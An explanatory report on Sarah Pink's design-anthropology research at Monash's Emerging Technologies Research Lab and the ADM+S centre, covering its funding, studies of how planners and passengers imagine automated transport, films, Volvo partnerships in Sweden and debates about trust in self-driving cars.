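# Sarah Pink's work at Monash's Emerging Technologies Research Lab and the ADM+S research centre

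## The lab, the research centre and Pink's posts in each

Sarah Pink is an anthropologist and documentary filmmaker who studies how people live with new technologies and what they expect of future ones. She works at Monash University in Melbourne, where she directs the Emerging Technologies Research Lab (ETLab), which she founded in 2018. She is also a chief investigator in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), hosted by RMIT University, also in Melbourne. The Australian Research Council (ARC) is a federal body that funds university research. The chief investigators on an ARC grant are the senior researchers who share responsibility for the work.

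ETLab and ADM+S share people and projects. Monash University lists ADM+S as one of ETLab's research projects, and ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025* lists ETLab among its collaborating organisations. ETLab is Pink's own lab, but at ADM+S, which has about 230 members and is directed by Julian Thomas, she is one senior researcher among many.

Pink trained in Britain, taking a first degree and a doctorate in anthropology at Kent and a master's in visual anthropology at Manchester, according to Monash University's *Professor Sarah Pink*. Her doctorate was on women and bullfighting in southern Spain, and she carried its method, ethnography, into her later work on driverless cars. Ethnographers learn how people live by spending time with them, observing, talking and often filming. Pink's textbook on filming as part of this research, *Doing Visual Ethnography*, came out in 2001 and has since reached a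 fourth edition.

Pink was a professor at Loughborough University before moving to Melbourne in 2012 to direct the Digital Ethnography Research Centre at RMIT University. She left for Monash to start ETLab in 2018. In November 2019 Monash announced her as a chief investigator in the planned ADM+S, whose funding began in August 2020. In July 2023 the ARC awarded her a Laureate Fellowship, one of its most senior personal grants, which she was due to take up in June 2024.

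### The Emerging Technologies Research Lab

ETLab is a joint initiative of Monash's art, design and architecture faculty and its information technology faculty, and Pink has an appointment in both. Monash lists the team's fields as design, anthropology, sociology, geography, architecture and education. The absence of computer science is a little surprising for a lab that is partly in an IT faculty, though the department it belongs to there is Human Centred Computing.

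The lab's subjects have changed. Around 2021 it had six research areas, listed in Monash University's *Emerging Technologies Research Lab* as energy, mobilities, technology and sustainability, health, "spatialities", and work and learning. By 2024 it emphasised energy and net zero, work and skills, and technology in finance, insurance and real estate. The current list, in Monash University's *Research programmes*, again has six entries. Energy, health and work remain from the older list, finance and property share a programme, and the Quantum Futures Collaboration and the FUTURES Hub, which Pink runs, are new.

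Mobility no longer has its own programme, but some mobility projects are still on the lab's list. *Professor Sarah Pink*, a Monash University staff profile, still lists autonomous vehicles and Mobility as a Service (planning, booking and paying for several kinds of transport through one digital platform) among her current projects. The profile also includes news from May 2026, but its description of her projects is probably much older.

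The digital sociologist Yolande Strengers, rather than Pink, leads the energy programme, according to *Yolande Stengers*, a 2025 profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy. Pink's research has received funding from national research councils in Australia, Britain, Sweden and Spain, from the European Union and from industry partners.

ETLab is an anthropologist's lab, and its researchers start from the person in the home, whereas engineers would normally start from the device. Engineers might, for example, build a sensor for an older person's home and measure how reliably it detects a fall. When McLean Care, an Australian aged-care provider, won a grant of A$1.15 million to trial smart-home technology, researchers from Monash and Deakin universities joined the trial, and ETLab made a documentary, *Smart Homes for Seniors*, about older people learning to live with the equipment.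 In Monash University's *Documentary release*, Pink asks viewers to take these residents' insights into account when they think about design.

The lab regularly makes films. It lists 17, dated from 2015 to 2025, and its researchers make them free to watch where they can. The first, *Laundry Lives*, is older than the lab. Several are by the filmmaker Jeni Lee, who is a research fellow at ADM+S's Monash node (the part of the centre at that university), according to the centre's *Jeni Lee*. The same film can therefore count as both an ETLab and an ADM+S production.

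This way of working has limits. A film about a handful of households can reveal a problem that no designer had thought of, and can do so more persuasively than a survey, but it can't show how many other households have the problem. It also can't establish whether the sensor works, so engineers still have to test that.

### Design anthropology and futures anthropology

One of the two labels Pink uses for her work is design anthropology, which means helping to design things and services as well as studying how people live with them. A conventional anthropologist might spend a year with commuters and then publish a book about commuting, whereas a design anthropologist would take what the commuters said to a workshop with the people planning the bus service, hoping to change the service. When Pink joined ADM+S, she said the aim was to "anticipate and intervene in human-technology relations as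 they develop", as quoted in iTWire's *Monash Uni researchers to explore automated decision-making technologies* (2019). Intervening makes the results harder for outsiders to judge, because the researcher has a stake in the design she is studying.

Futures anthropology is the study of how people imagine, expect and prepare for what has not yet happened. Ethnographers cannot observe the future, so they study the present, such as how a family talks about next summer's heat or what it buys in case the power fails. Pink contrasts this with foresight, the practice of drawing up scenarios to guide planning, which she considers too dominated by consultants. ResearchPod's *Futures anthropology, foresight and the polycrisis*, a podcast she recorded with Susan Halford of Britain's Centre for Sociodigital Futures, discusses the complaint that foresight often excludes other kinds of knowledge about the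 future while sustaining a consulting industry. In a talk whose abstract is in Malmö University's *Rethinking How We Engage With Futures*, she also criticises academics, arguing that neither theorising about the future nor foresight that includes the public is enough, and that experts of different kinds have to work together.

The criticism of foresight seems fair, though limited. People are often wrong about how they will use a technology they have never tried, and an anthropologist who carefully records their expectations will record those mistakes too. Such findings are better evidence about people's present hopes and habits than about life in 2050.

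### The Laureate Fellowship and the FUTURES Hub

Pink's largest personal grant, an Australian Research Council (ARC) Laureate Fellowship, funds this sort of research. The ARC's *2023 Laureate Profile* lists the fellowship at A$3,074,590, for a project called "The impact of human futures on Australia's digital and net zero transition". It was one of 17 awarded that year and the only one in Victoria, according to Monash University's *World-leading design anthropologist awarded $3M ARC Australian Laureate Fellowship*. It runs for five years, to 2029.

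The project starts from Australia's ambitions to be among the top ten digital economies by 2030 and to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050. Pink's premise is that neither will happen, or at least not fairly, unless the plans fit how people live. Her team therefore asks how the new technologies and policies will affect everyday life, and how people will improvise with them and so change the course of the transition. The second question is more distinctive. For example, if planners assume that households will charge their cars when electricity is cheap, an ethnographer will want to know what people do when those hours clash with dinner.

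The research covers homes, workplaces and cities, mostly in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia. The team aims to produce "large-scale qualitative models" of possible futures and combine them with quantitative forecasts. Neither the ARC nor Monash explains in its announcement how the team will combine them. This looks like the hard part, because an account of why a family runs its air conditioner all night doesn't provide numbers to add to a forecast of peak demand.

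The FUTURES Hub, which Monash launched in 2024, is the fellowship's home within ETLab. Monash University's *FUTURES Hub* lists a team of five: Pink, the research fellows Melisa Duque and Robert Lundberg, and two doctoral students. The hub's partners include overseas universities, a design consultancy and a children's charity. It has released short films on care, trust and troubleshooting. Its work also extends beyond fieldwork. For a recent report on the construction industry, which Monash University's *News and events* summarises, the researchers examined how industry, consultancy and government reports present the industry's future, and identified the trends that those visions rely on.

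### How ADM+S works

Automated decision-making (ADM) means delegating a decision to a machine, which decides based on input data. An everyday example is emergency braking, in which the car detects an obstacle and brakes before the driver has reacted. Another is a ride-hailing app choosing which driver gets a trip.

ADM+S studies such systems and tries to make them "responsible, ethical and inclusive". The Australian Research Council's *Grant Award View* (2019), the official record of the grant, lists A$31,783,576 in federal funding. The council's *Grant Award View* (2021) lists A$34,961,933.60, exactly 10 per cent more. Australia's goods and services tax is also 10 per cent, so the difference is probably tax and not extra money for research.

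Some sources also give a figure of A$71 million. This includes A$39.3 million that universities and partner organisations promised, according to UNSW Sydney (2019), part of it as in-kind support. QUT's *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence* (2021) describes the total as "grants of up to $71 million", which overstates the grant funding.

The grant was originally to run from January 2020 to December 2026, but the ARC later moved the dates, and it now runs from 27 August 2020 to 26 August 2027. As of December 2026, the centre has less than nine months of this funding left. The centre formally launched at a reception in December 2021, more than a year after the grant began.

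Eight universities make up the centre: RMIT, QUT, Monash, Swinburne, Melbourne, Queensland, Sydney and New South Wales. In 2025 it had 20 partner organisations, including the broadcaster ABC, the Australian Red Cross, Google Australia and Halmstad University in Sweden.

The centre divides its research into four programs and four focus areas that cut across them. The programs, named Data, Machines, Institutions and People, each deal with one element of automated decision-making. The focus areas each deal with a sector: news and media, mobilities, health, and social services. The ride-hailing app, for example, falls under mobilities. Researchers in the Data program could ask what the company collects about its drivers, those in Institutions what the law allows it to do with the information, and those in People how drivers learn to work around the app.

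The four focus areas are also where the centre works most closely with industry and other outside partners. ADM+S says it chose them partly because automated systems are already common there, and partly because governments and communities have long managed serious risks in these sectors, so an untested system could do widespread damage.

### What Pink was responsible for

In 2019, Monash University's *Monash researchers to explore automated decision-making technologies in new ARC centre* named Pink as leader of the transport focus area, then called Transport and Mobility, and co-leader of the People program. Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar, led the Monash node and co-led the Data program.

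By 2022 Pink was sharing leadership of the focus area with Flora Salim, a computer scientist. Dela Cruz (2023), in *Prof Sarah Pink awarded 2023 Australian Laureate Fellowship*, an article on the centre's website, calls Pink co-leader of both the focus area and the People program. So for at least part of the period an anthropologist and a computer scientist ran the transport research together, and Pink was not solely responsible for everything the area produced.

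The area has also grown. It is now called Mobilities, which covers the movement of people and things and the services, habits and technologies that movement depends on. Its official scope is transport, energy and migration, and its sectors include public transport, navigation services, walking and cycling, migration services and energy systems. The ADM+S list of Mobilities projects is broader still, with entries on insurance pricing and public interest litigation, so a project's presence on the list is weak evidence that it had much to do with transport. Pink's own transport research was narrower, consisting of studies of what industry and government expect of automation and films with people whom transport plans tend to overlook.

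As of late 2026, Pink directs ETLab and the FUTURES Hub at Monash and holds the Laureate Fellowship. ADM+S's *Sarah Pink* lists her as a chief investigator at the Monash node and mentions no leadership of a program or focus area. The centre's annual report for 2025 lists her as one of three chief investigators on a project about automation and ecosystems. The same report lists Salim and Andrejevic, but not Pink, among the 16 members of the executive committee, which oversees the centre's strategy, research projects and budgets.

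## What planners expect of automated transport, and whom they overlook

Most of Pink's transport research at ADM+S was part of one project, Future Automated Mobilities, which looked at how industry, governments and ordinary travellers imagine automated transport. Pink was its chief investigator, but other people led much of the work. ADM+S's *Future Automated Mobilities* lists Thao Phan, a researcher at Monash, as lead investigator. Emma Quilty, an anthropologist, analysed what the industry publishes, and Jeni Lee led the filmmaking.

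For the project's scoping study, Quilty reviewed the industry's documents, and then she and Pink interviewed people who work in the industry.

### Sixty reports and three invented passengers

Quilty, Pink, Phan and Lee published the review in August 2022. According to InnovationAus, an Australian technology news site, it covers 60 industry and policy reports from 2015 to 2021, 46 of them specifically about Australia. Eleven came from federal, state and territory governments, and three from the National Transport Commission, which develops shared transport rules for the states and territories. *The Problem with Pod Man* (Quilty, 2022), a conference abstract from that June, gives the total as 58, so the team presumably added two reports afterwards.

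Quilty found five recurring claims: automated vehicles will make roads safer, reduce congestion, give more people access to transport, make communities more sustainable and resilient, and make travel more convenient. Without arguing that all of these are false, she mainly objects that the reports treat an automated, car-dependent future as inevitable and then discuss how to prepare for it.

This is technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops along a set course and that society must adapt to it. A determinist planner asks how to get a city ready for driverless cars, while another might ask which trips people find hard now and whether a driverless car or a more frequent bus would help them more. Quilty also draws on the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who objects to treating messy social problems as neat ones that an algorithm can solve, usually called techno-solutionism.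 That is a slightly different mistake from determinism, because someone could think driverless cars are inevitable and still expect them to solve very little.

The team invented three passengers to show who would benefit from the future described in these reports. The best known is Pod Man, a professional, able-bodied and usually male passenger who rides alone in an electric pod and works on the way. If he lives 40 minutes from his office, not having to drive gives him up to 80 more minutes of working time a day.

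A mother might take a toddler to childcare, walk an older child to school, go to work, collect a prescription for her own mother and then pick up both children. Her longest trip might take 12 minutes, with a toddler beside her, so she would get little work done in a self-driving car. She would still have to unbuckle the child and walk to the door. Quilty says women are more likely than men to make several short trips like these, and to make them on foot or by public transport, where a self-driving car doesn't help. She expects women's journeys to become longer, harder and less safe if planners keep designing around employment.

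The contrast is useful, but a review of documents is not enough to support the forecast. A driverless car might help the mother more than it helps Pod Man. One transport planner whom Quilty and Pink later interviewed imagined a car collecting children from school by itself. That would save the mother some trips, though parents might not allow it.

Family Man, the second invented passenger, sits at the front of the car and uses a voice assistant to control appliances in the car and at home, while his wife looks after the children. The team uses him to criticise old-fashioned gender roles and to warn that insurers could mine the assistant's data. Student Man is young and good with apps, and his travel is subsidised, which makes him the ideal customer for Mobility as a Service. He has so many options that choosing becomes stressful, while people who can't use the apps, or who live where the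 services don't run, are stuck with slower transport.

These figures are satire, as Quilty acknowledges, and Pod Man is based partly on earlier research into advertisements for futuristic vehicles, not only on the 60 reports. He is a good reminder to designers that other people travel too, but a count of how many reports discuss school runs would be better evidence of neglect. The review's more direct finding is that the reports promise wider access but don't address how to involve historically disadvantaged groups, even though the expected early users are an "urban elite".

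### Interviews with 24 people in the industry

A company's staff may doubt the claims it publishes, so the second part of the study was based on interviews with staff. In *Automated Decision-Making for Future Transport Mobilities*, Quilty and Pink (2023) report on interviews with 24 people, recruited to match the kinds of organisation in the first review. Six worked in government departments, five for peak bodies (which represent or advise an industry), five for technology providers and three for consultancies. Two directed research centres. A car manufacturer, a mining company and a not-for-profit organisation supplied one participant each. All but three participants were in Australia. Each video interview lasted about an hour.

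Twenty-two of the 24 were optimistic about automated decision-making in transport, and most thought that more automation was inevitable. Yet more than half questioned whether the industry had overhyped the benefits. People can be sure that a technology is coming and still doubt predictions of when it will arrive. A project manager at a technology company recalled a 2015 graph with a forecast that more than 40 per cent of vehicles on the roads would be autonomous by 2021.

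People in the industry disagree more than its documents suggest. The director of one research centre expressed almost pure technological determinism, saying that if the technology works well and makes economic sense, it will come whatever society and regulators do. A technical director at an engineering consultancy argued the opposite, that cities should design streets around how people want to live and make the technology fit: "I don't think the tail should wag the dog."

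In the journal editorial *Anticipatory automated mobilities*, Phan and Pink (2025) take the criticism of determinism further. They argue that automated systems increasingly shape how people understand and govern the present, as if the predicted future had already arrived. For example, a council might cancel a bus route because it expects robotaxis, and passengers would lose their bus even if the robotaxis never came.

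Only one of the 24 participants offered a definition of automated decision-making (ADM), the term in the ADM+S centre's name, and the participant from the car manufacturer needed reminding what the initials meant. This reflects their vocabulary more than ignorance. One research centre director explained that an automated vehicle obviously makes automated decisions, so his organisation didn't need a separate word for it. Participants were also vague about artificial intelligence, which the same director described as "machine cleverness".

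Many of the planners followed the field through LinkedIn and Twitter, and most preferred short articles to long technical reports. They also read the big consultancies' reports, though several distrusted them. These shared sources may help explain why Quilty found such similar language across the 60 documents.

Almost all participants imagined a future with privately used self-driving cars. They also discussed automated trucks, farm machinery, ports, delivery bikes and shuttles that take people to the station. Cost was often part of the appeal. The mining participant said each piece of equipment needs four people, which gives the company a strong reason to automate. Others worried that drivers would lose their jobs. Ten participants raised privacy. An analyst at a peak body pointed out that Tesla could "flip a switch" and put perhaps 2,000 automated vehicles on Australian roads overnight.

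#### How planners learn what passengers want

Participants told Quilty and Pink that consumers' needs mattered to them. Their organisations mostly used surveys to identify those needs, along with forums, focus groups and formal consultations. These methods often begin after someone has chosen a technology. One peak body regularly surveys the public about what worries them and where they would welcome automated vehicles. This measures acceptance of the vehicles and may not reveal that someone would rather have a better footpath.

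An executive in a state transport department described a more open process, in which surveys lead to workshops and people help develop prototypes. But the executive also said the government knows too little about how people get to and from the station, whereas Google can track them through their phones. Mobility as a Service apps could provide that information, though the executive admitted this was "a bit Big Brother".

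When asked who automation would affect, participants mentioned public transport users, families and people with limited mobility. The state executive worried about young women walking home from the train at night. A transport planner cited research that found people were less likely to use an autonomous bus without a conductor, and that some retired people liked to ring a taxi driver they knew. Keeping a conductor on a driverless bus would limit the savings on wages.

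#### What is different about Australia

Distance came up repeatedly. Australia's long highways make automated freight attractive and are easier for automated vehicles than city streets. But in the countryside, the "first and last mile" between home and public transport can be 60 or 70 kilometres, too far for a slow shuttle. Vehicles from America and most of Europe also need modifying to drive on the left, and Melbourne adds the difficulty of hook turns, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane.

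Participants also described a strong car culture, in which cars are status symbols, a sign of success in some migrant communities and part of South Australia's identity. But the engineering consultant said Australians depend on cars largely because planners built for cars. If he is right, car dependence is partly a policy choice that planners could change.

#### How far to trust the interviews

Quilty and Pink used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further participants. This is a sensible way to reach busy experts, but people tend to suggest others they know and often agree with, so the 22 optimists don't show that 92 per cent of the industry is optimistic. People who build or regulate automated vehicles for a living are also more likely than most to think the vehicles have a future.

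The questions may also have influenced the answers. Trust became a theme, which is unsurprising because the interviewers asked about barriers to "acceptance" and "trust" and then used their question list to develop the categories for analysis.

The interviews took place soon after Australia's COVID-19 lockdowns, when people were thinking about working from home and had been to few conferences. Pink was already talking about the interviews in October 2022, so at least some took place before ChatGPT's release, and the vague definitions of AI may be out of date.

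Quilty and Pink also chose not to criticise participants' assumptions. This keeps the focus on what the industry thinks, but it leaves doubtful claims unchallenged. For example, one participant says it would save energy if everyone drove an electric car instead of taking heavy trams that often run empty. That depends on how full the trams are, and the report gives no figures. The report records what participants believe, and readers would need other sources to check whether those beliefs are true.

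### Films and workshops that start from passengers

The project's films start with people whom the industry seldom pictures as its customers. For *Flight Paths, Freeways and Railroads*, Lee accompanied two blind people and one deaf person on journeys through cities and regional areas in 2021. Each person's commute provides the story of a short film, and travelling together was meant to prompt reflection, according to ADM+S's *Flight Paths, Freeways and Railroads*. Travelling together has an advantage over an office interview, where a traveller may not think to mention an obstacle they deal with every day. Monash University's *Flight Paths, Freeways and Open Roads*, another description of the project, also mentions migrants among the participants.

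Three people can't represent all blind and deaf travellers. To learn how someone would cope in a driverless car, researchers need people who have ridden in one, not a film of an ordinary commute. A report by Silverman for the American Foundation for the Blind has a section on such rides. Monash University's *Flight Paths, Freeways and Railroads* lists advocacy among the Australian films' aims and describes them as critical of determinist views, so viewers can expect a case for inclusive design rather than a neutral survey.

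*Highway to the Sky* came out of a workshop that the art therapist Isabelle Ashford ran with three neurodiverse artists. According to ADM+S, the artists used collage, artworks and dance to imagine future travel. Ashford first asked how they travelled now, then what they found difficult, and finally what their perfect journey would be.

The transcript of ADM+S's film *Highway to the Sky* (2023) includes details that a planner's survey would probably miss. Eleanor Perkins, who has an auditory processing disorder, relies on noise-cancelling earbuds in public and needs a couple of hours to prepare for a trip to the city. She designed a bullet train with individual pods, where passengers could shut the door, hear almost nothing and change the walls to a beach or a favourite colour. Alexandra Hill imagined skating along the sand. Michael Noble likes the freedom of driving and thinks driverless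 cars would be unsafe while they share the road with human drivers.

Perkins's train complicates the criticism of Pod Man, because it shows that a private pod can be an access feature. In *Watch Highway to the Sky on ADM+S YouTube* (Dela Cruz, 2023), Lee says that the participants' desire to feel "cocooned and safe" stood out. Pod Man has something close to that, and it may be what makes travel bearable for someone overwhelmed by noise. Perkins also thought the world already had too many cars, and she put her pods inside a train that everyone could share.

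*She's Not Alone* is a nine-minute drama about Lina, whose rideshare driver takes her the wrong way and won't let her out. Lee and Quilty produced it with She's A Crowd, a social enterprise that works to end gender-based violence. In the transcript (ADM+S, 2023), Lina watches the car move away from her destination on the app's map, and the help button doesn't work. She gets away because a passer-by stops to help. In *She's Not Alone premieres on ADM+S YouTube*, Dela Cruz (2023) writes that trip-sharing features give only an illusion of safety, because they don't bring anyone to intervene.

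The film is based on a real story, but an actor plays Lina, and we can't learn from it whether trip-sharing deters some drivers. It shows clearly that knowing where a passenger is doesn't rescue her. It is also an unintended argument for driverless taxis, since the danger to Lina is the driver. A robotaxi would remove him, but a passenger in trouble would then have nobody on board to ask for help.

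Phan led *Seeing the Road Ahead*, which drew on popular culture and public workshops to offer alternatives to the industry's vision of self-driving cars. *Visions of the road ahead* (Campbell and Dela Cruz, 2022) announced one workshop, where visitors to Melbourne Design Week could cut up corporate and science-fiction images to make their own collages. Collage lets people express hopes that a questionnaire might miss. But people who spend a Saturday afternoon at a design workshop are not typical commuters, and ADM+S's *Seeing the Road Ahead* states that the goal was to "counter corporate and industry visions".

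In October 2022 ADM+S held a two-day symposium on "hope, justice, and care" for researchers and industry. *Future Automated Mobilities* (Nickels, 2022) lists speakers from Volvo Cars, Cisco, the National Transport Commission, Queensland's transport department and a charity for children with disabilities, among others. Pink wanted them to discuss what could go right as well as what could go wrong, which is a fair response to the complaint that academics only criticise.

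At smaller workshops in December 2023, participants proposed "slow mobility". *Collective ideas to drive the future of automated mobilities* (Nickels, 2023) describes this as planning for travel that is familiar and feels safe, as well as for speed and low cost. The idea is appealing but still vague. A transport department would need to know which journeys should be slower and who would accept the delay.

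The invitation to these workshops, Monash University's *Future Automated Mobilities workshops (by invitation)*, made much bolder claims, stating that self-driving cars won't solve environmental problems but are also "not going to kill people or take people's jobs away". The claim about deaths was already wrong, since a self-driving Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The project's own interviews didn't support the claim about jobs. A transport planner expected many job losses, and a federal official singled out truck and taxi drivers.

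### Self-driving cars in late 2026

In ADM+S's podcast *Automated Decision-Making in Transport and Mobilities* (2022), Pink accepted that self-driving cars already ran in a few places "in very very limited ways", and she expected some on the roads in future. But she thought they might never arrive in the form people first imagined. She had planned to study them on a road around Gothenburg in Sweden in 2020, but there were none to study. She said the promised benefits had hardly changed since she began this work in 2014. She described a cycle in which a technology attracts hype and hope, then gradually disappears as another replaces it.

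Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was offering driverless taxis in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It is also preparing to expand abroad, and Baidu began a driverless taxi service in Wuhan, China, in 2022.

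The description "very limited" is therefore out of date, as is the complaint in *Future Automated Mobilities* (2022), ADM+S's event page for the symposium, that self-driving cars were not yet on the roads.

Pink's doubt about the form automated vehicles would take has held up better. The successful service is a company's taxi fleet working in particular areas, not a car that people own and can send anywhere. But this was a safe prediction, because hardly any technology arrives exactly as first imagined. It would have been stronger if she had specified which features would be missing and by when.

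Her doubts about the promised benefits also have some support. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, which counts against the claim about congestion. Ordinary taxis also drive without passengers, so Waymo's cars should be compared with them as well as with private cars. On access, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) quotes the head of a San Diego seniors' charity, who says that the cars help older people do more. This is plausible, but the source is Waymo's own blog, which is unlikely to quote dissatisfied customers.

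Australia is much further behind. Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) reports that Tesla is seeking the federal government's support to begin trials. Earlier work was also experimental. iMOVE's *Safely deploying automated vehicles on Australian roads* describes how Queensland's transport department used two research prototypes to prepare its roads and road users.

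The law has been part of the difficulty. One of Quilty and Pink's participants feared that an importer would face "eight different flavours of regulation" across the states and territories. In 2024 the federal government consulted on a single national safety law for automated vehicles, which it then aimed to have in place in 2026. Australia already leads the world in self-driving haul trucks, which work in open-cut mines and carry no passengers.

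## Partnerships with Volvo Cars and the energy sector

Pink has also worked with the kinds of companies whose expectations she questions. She has studied self-driving cars in Sweden since 2014, mainly with Volvo Cars and Halmstad University. In Australia, she and Yolande Strengers have studied household electricity use with companies that run the power networks.

### Research on self-driving cars before they arrived

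Volvo planned to have families in Gothenburg try self-driving cars in real traffic, according to Just Auto's *Volvo names family helping develop autonomous cars*. Pink and her colleagues followed this trial, called Drive Me, in a project run by Volvo and Halmstad. Funding came through FFI, a partnership in which the Swedish government and the car industry jointly pay for research.

*Human Expectations and Experiences of Autonomous Driving* (Rydström, Pink and colleagues, 2018) reports that five families were to have a test car for a year and a half. The law and the limits of the technology required the driver to stay in charge at all times, even though the car could often keep its own speed, distance and lane. Although this wasn't what Volvo had promised, the researchers gained useful knowledge of how families live with advanced driver assistance.

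The researchers visited the families at home and asked them to draw their usual routes and how they arranged their belongings in the car. A couple of months into the trial, the researchers rode to work with them. The families had hoped that automation would make daily life more relaxed, but they worried about losing their driving skills and about where their things would go if they shared a car. Drivers had also found their own uses for the technology. For example, they adjusted the distance to the car in front, which is also a safety margin, to let other drivers merge or to keep them out.

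The team also filmed 15 commuters on their way to work. Most valued their smartphones more than their cars and said they would give up the car if they had to choose. The choice was hypothetical, but their answers suggest that a carmaker should consider the phone before designing another screen.

Volvo studied full automation with a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes the car is driving itself. On a test track, participants read, ate and worked in the car, and said they trusted it. The researchers also interviewed participants in their own cars on the way to and from the track, and found that the ride had given them new ideas about what they would want from a self-driving car.

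Volvo coordinated a related project, Trust in Intelligent Cars, from October 2017 to May 2020. RISE, a Swedish research institute, ran the experiments, and its *Trust in Intelligent Cars* gives a total budget of about SEK 12.4 million. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, contributed SEK 6.1 million, according to its *TIC*, and the partners presumably covered the rest. The team found that people behave differently as they get used to an automated car, so a single test drive is a poor guide to how they will use it a year later.

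Pink's planned 2020 study in Gothenburg then did not go ahead because no self-driving cars were available. By then, the Swedish team was also working on a project that didn't require them.

### How residents, cities and a carmaker designed transport together

This project was called A Human Approach, or AHA. The first round, in 2018 and 2019, brought together Volvo's developers, planners from Gothenburg and Helsingborg, and researchers from Halmstad, with SEK 2.0 million from the innovation agency, according to Vinnova's *Co-designing future smart urban mobility services*. The second round ran until August 2022 and added two public transport organisations, Skånetrafiken and Västtrafik. Vaike Fors of Halmstad led it, and Pink contributed to the ethnography.

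*Methodology Catalogue* (Brodersen, Ebbesson and colleagues, 2022) describes the method the researchers developed, which starts with fieldwork, in this case in two very different suburbs. Drottninghög in Helsingborg is an estate of about 3,000 people, 15 minutes from the city centre by bus. Bergum-Gunnilse, on the semi-rural edge of Gothenburg, has houses up to three kilometres from a bus stop. The researchers interviewed residents online, asked them to keep written and photographic diaries of their journeys, and followed in a second car while residents led them around the area.

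The fieldwork in Drottninghög cast doubt on the problem the team had set out to solve, because many residents enjoyed the first and last mile of their journeys. Planners worry about this part of a journey, and carmakers hope to cover it with automated shuttles. One woman's walk to her job at the library takes two or three minutes, or longer when neighbours stop her to talk. A shuttle would save her almost no time, and she would lose those conversations.

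Next, residents aged 15 to 75 met in small groups of friends, neighbours or teammates and used a map of their area to plan a shared transport service. The researchers sorted their ideas into four services: an on-demand self-driving pod, a system for organising lifts to clubs and schools, large vehicles for occasional hire, and a small off-road bus with a fixed timetable.

People were more worried about sharing a small pod with strangers than about the automation. One proposed solution was to restrict some trips to a known group, such as a boys' football team. For the bus, the team noted that a human driver would add safety, flexibility and company.

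In separate two-hour workshops, residents imagined journeys further in the future. They had to specify who was travelling, how, when and why, and what the journey would mean to that person. They produced 21 scenarios, which the researchers turned into a board game about resilience, opportunity and community. In one scenario, which involves no new technology, a 75-year-old woman walks her granddaughter to handball practice because they talk more freely side by side.

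The researchers then gave this material to designers from the car industry. In two two-hour online sessions, the designers studied the area, chose a resident to design for and wrote a story about a service that would help. Larger groups from the partner organisations discussed the four resulting stories. The team also made "Friction Cards" to interrupt designers who assume that everything will go smoothly. One reads: "You got banned from the service for something your kids did."

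In the last step, staff from the two cities named four planning problems, including the habit of judging transport by cost and time alone, and drafted a guideline for each. Mixed groups from the cities, industry, public transport and universities then worked on the drafts.

The project produced the method, its tools and two concepts: travel services organised around a community's values, and temporary "pop-up" mobility hubs. Drive Sweden's *AHA II* (2022), the project's final report, adds that two new European projects were to use the tools. The book chapter *Sustainable Automated Futures*, by members of the team, presents the method as transferable. Two contrasting suburbs are a reasonable start, but to show that the method transfers, people who didn't invent it need to make it work somewhere else.

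The method's best feature is that it makes designers start with a particular person, who may not want their product. Its main weakness is that it has no step for finding out whether anyone would use the finished service. The participants were also recruited as groups of friends, who may have found sharing with strangers less attractive than someone who travels alone would.

### Can designers build trust into a car?

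Pink's argument about trust grew out of this research and starts with a criticism of how researchers study trust. In *Trusting autonomous vehicles*, Raats, Fors and Pink (2020) reviewed 258 empirical studies of trust in automation. They found that theorists accept that trust depends on wider circumstances, but researchers mostly run experiments in simulated environments and focus on whether people rely on the machine. Someone who relaxes in a simulator might still refuse to send her child to school in the same car.

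Pink and her colleagues also hold that trust is both a judgement about performance and a feeling, which is partly physical and often unspoken. This feeling changes with experience and can depend as much on other people as on the machine, as it did for the residents who were wary of strangers in the pod.

Trust also concerns things that haven't happened yet. In *Sensuous futures* (2021), Pink calls it an "anticipatory concept" and proposes studying it through what people sense and expect. In the Volvo project, for example, members of a Swedish Tesla forum had begun to experience the car through online discussion before they owned one. Pink (2024) adds that everyday life is messy and uncertain, and that people's improvisations upset the futures that others predict for them.

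If all this is right, a company can't design trust into a product and then expect the public to accept it, because trust also depends on things designers don't control, such as a passenger's neighbours, past experiences and plans for the evening.

In *Can We Trust Technology?*, published by Routledge in April 2025, Pink and Emma Quilty ask whether designers can plausibly produce trustworthy technologies, and whether it is realistic to expect that people will ever truly trust them. The book is more sceptical than the 2018 Volvo report Pink co-wrote, which offered insights into creating the circumstances for trust "through design". The two positions are compatible if designers can encourage trust without guaranteeing it.

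Researchers in human factors, the study of how people operate machines, instead usually measure trust and ask whether it matches what the machine can do. Ekman (2020) argues in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Automated Vehicles* that the aim is an appropriate level of trust, not simply more of it. Hu, Xing and colleagues point out in *Trust evaluation of automated vehicles* that drivers who trust a car too little lose its benefits, and those who trust it too much may misuse it.

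Designers can use this approach to work out what to change. Karlsson, Bligård and colleagues (2017) had 18 people ride in a car with a hidden driver, who drove defensively on one run and aggressively on the other. Using questionnaires and interviews, they found that people generally trusted the defensive style more because they could more easily tell what the car would do. The aggressive style sometimes seemed more efficient but was unpredictable at other times. A carmaker could respond by making the car slow down earlier at a crossing, for example.

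The human factors view explains danger better than Pink's account does. If a car can keep its lane but may miss an obstacle, a driver who feels safe enough to read is making a mistake, however real the feeling is. Pink's account describes the feeling well but gives no obvious standard for calling it mistaken. This matters for the project's Wizard of Oz study, in which participants were trusting a human driver they couldn't see. Rydström and two colleagues titled their paper "Drivers quickly trust autonomous cars". People who trust an unfamiliar machine that quickly might also trust a bad one, so the finding may not be entirely good news for Volvo.

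Pink's view better explains why people refuse a machine that works. Even if a pod were perfectly reliable, a parent would still wonder who else was in it. Hoppe (2024), in *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles*, gives her some support from outside anthropology, noting that people's existing attitudes to self-driving cars can outweigh how useful they find the cars.

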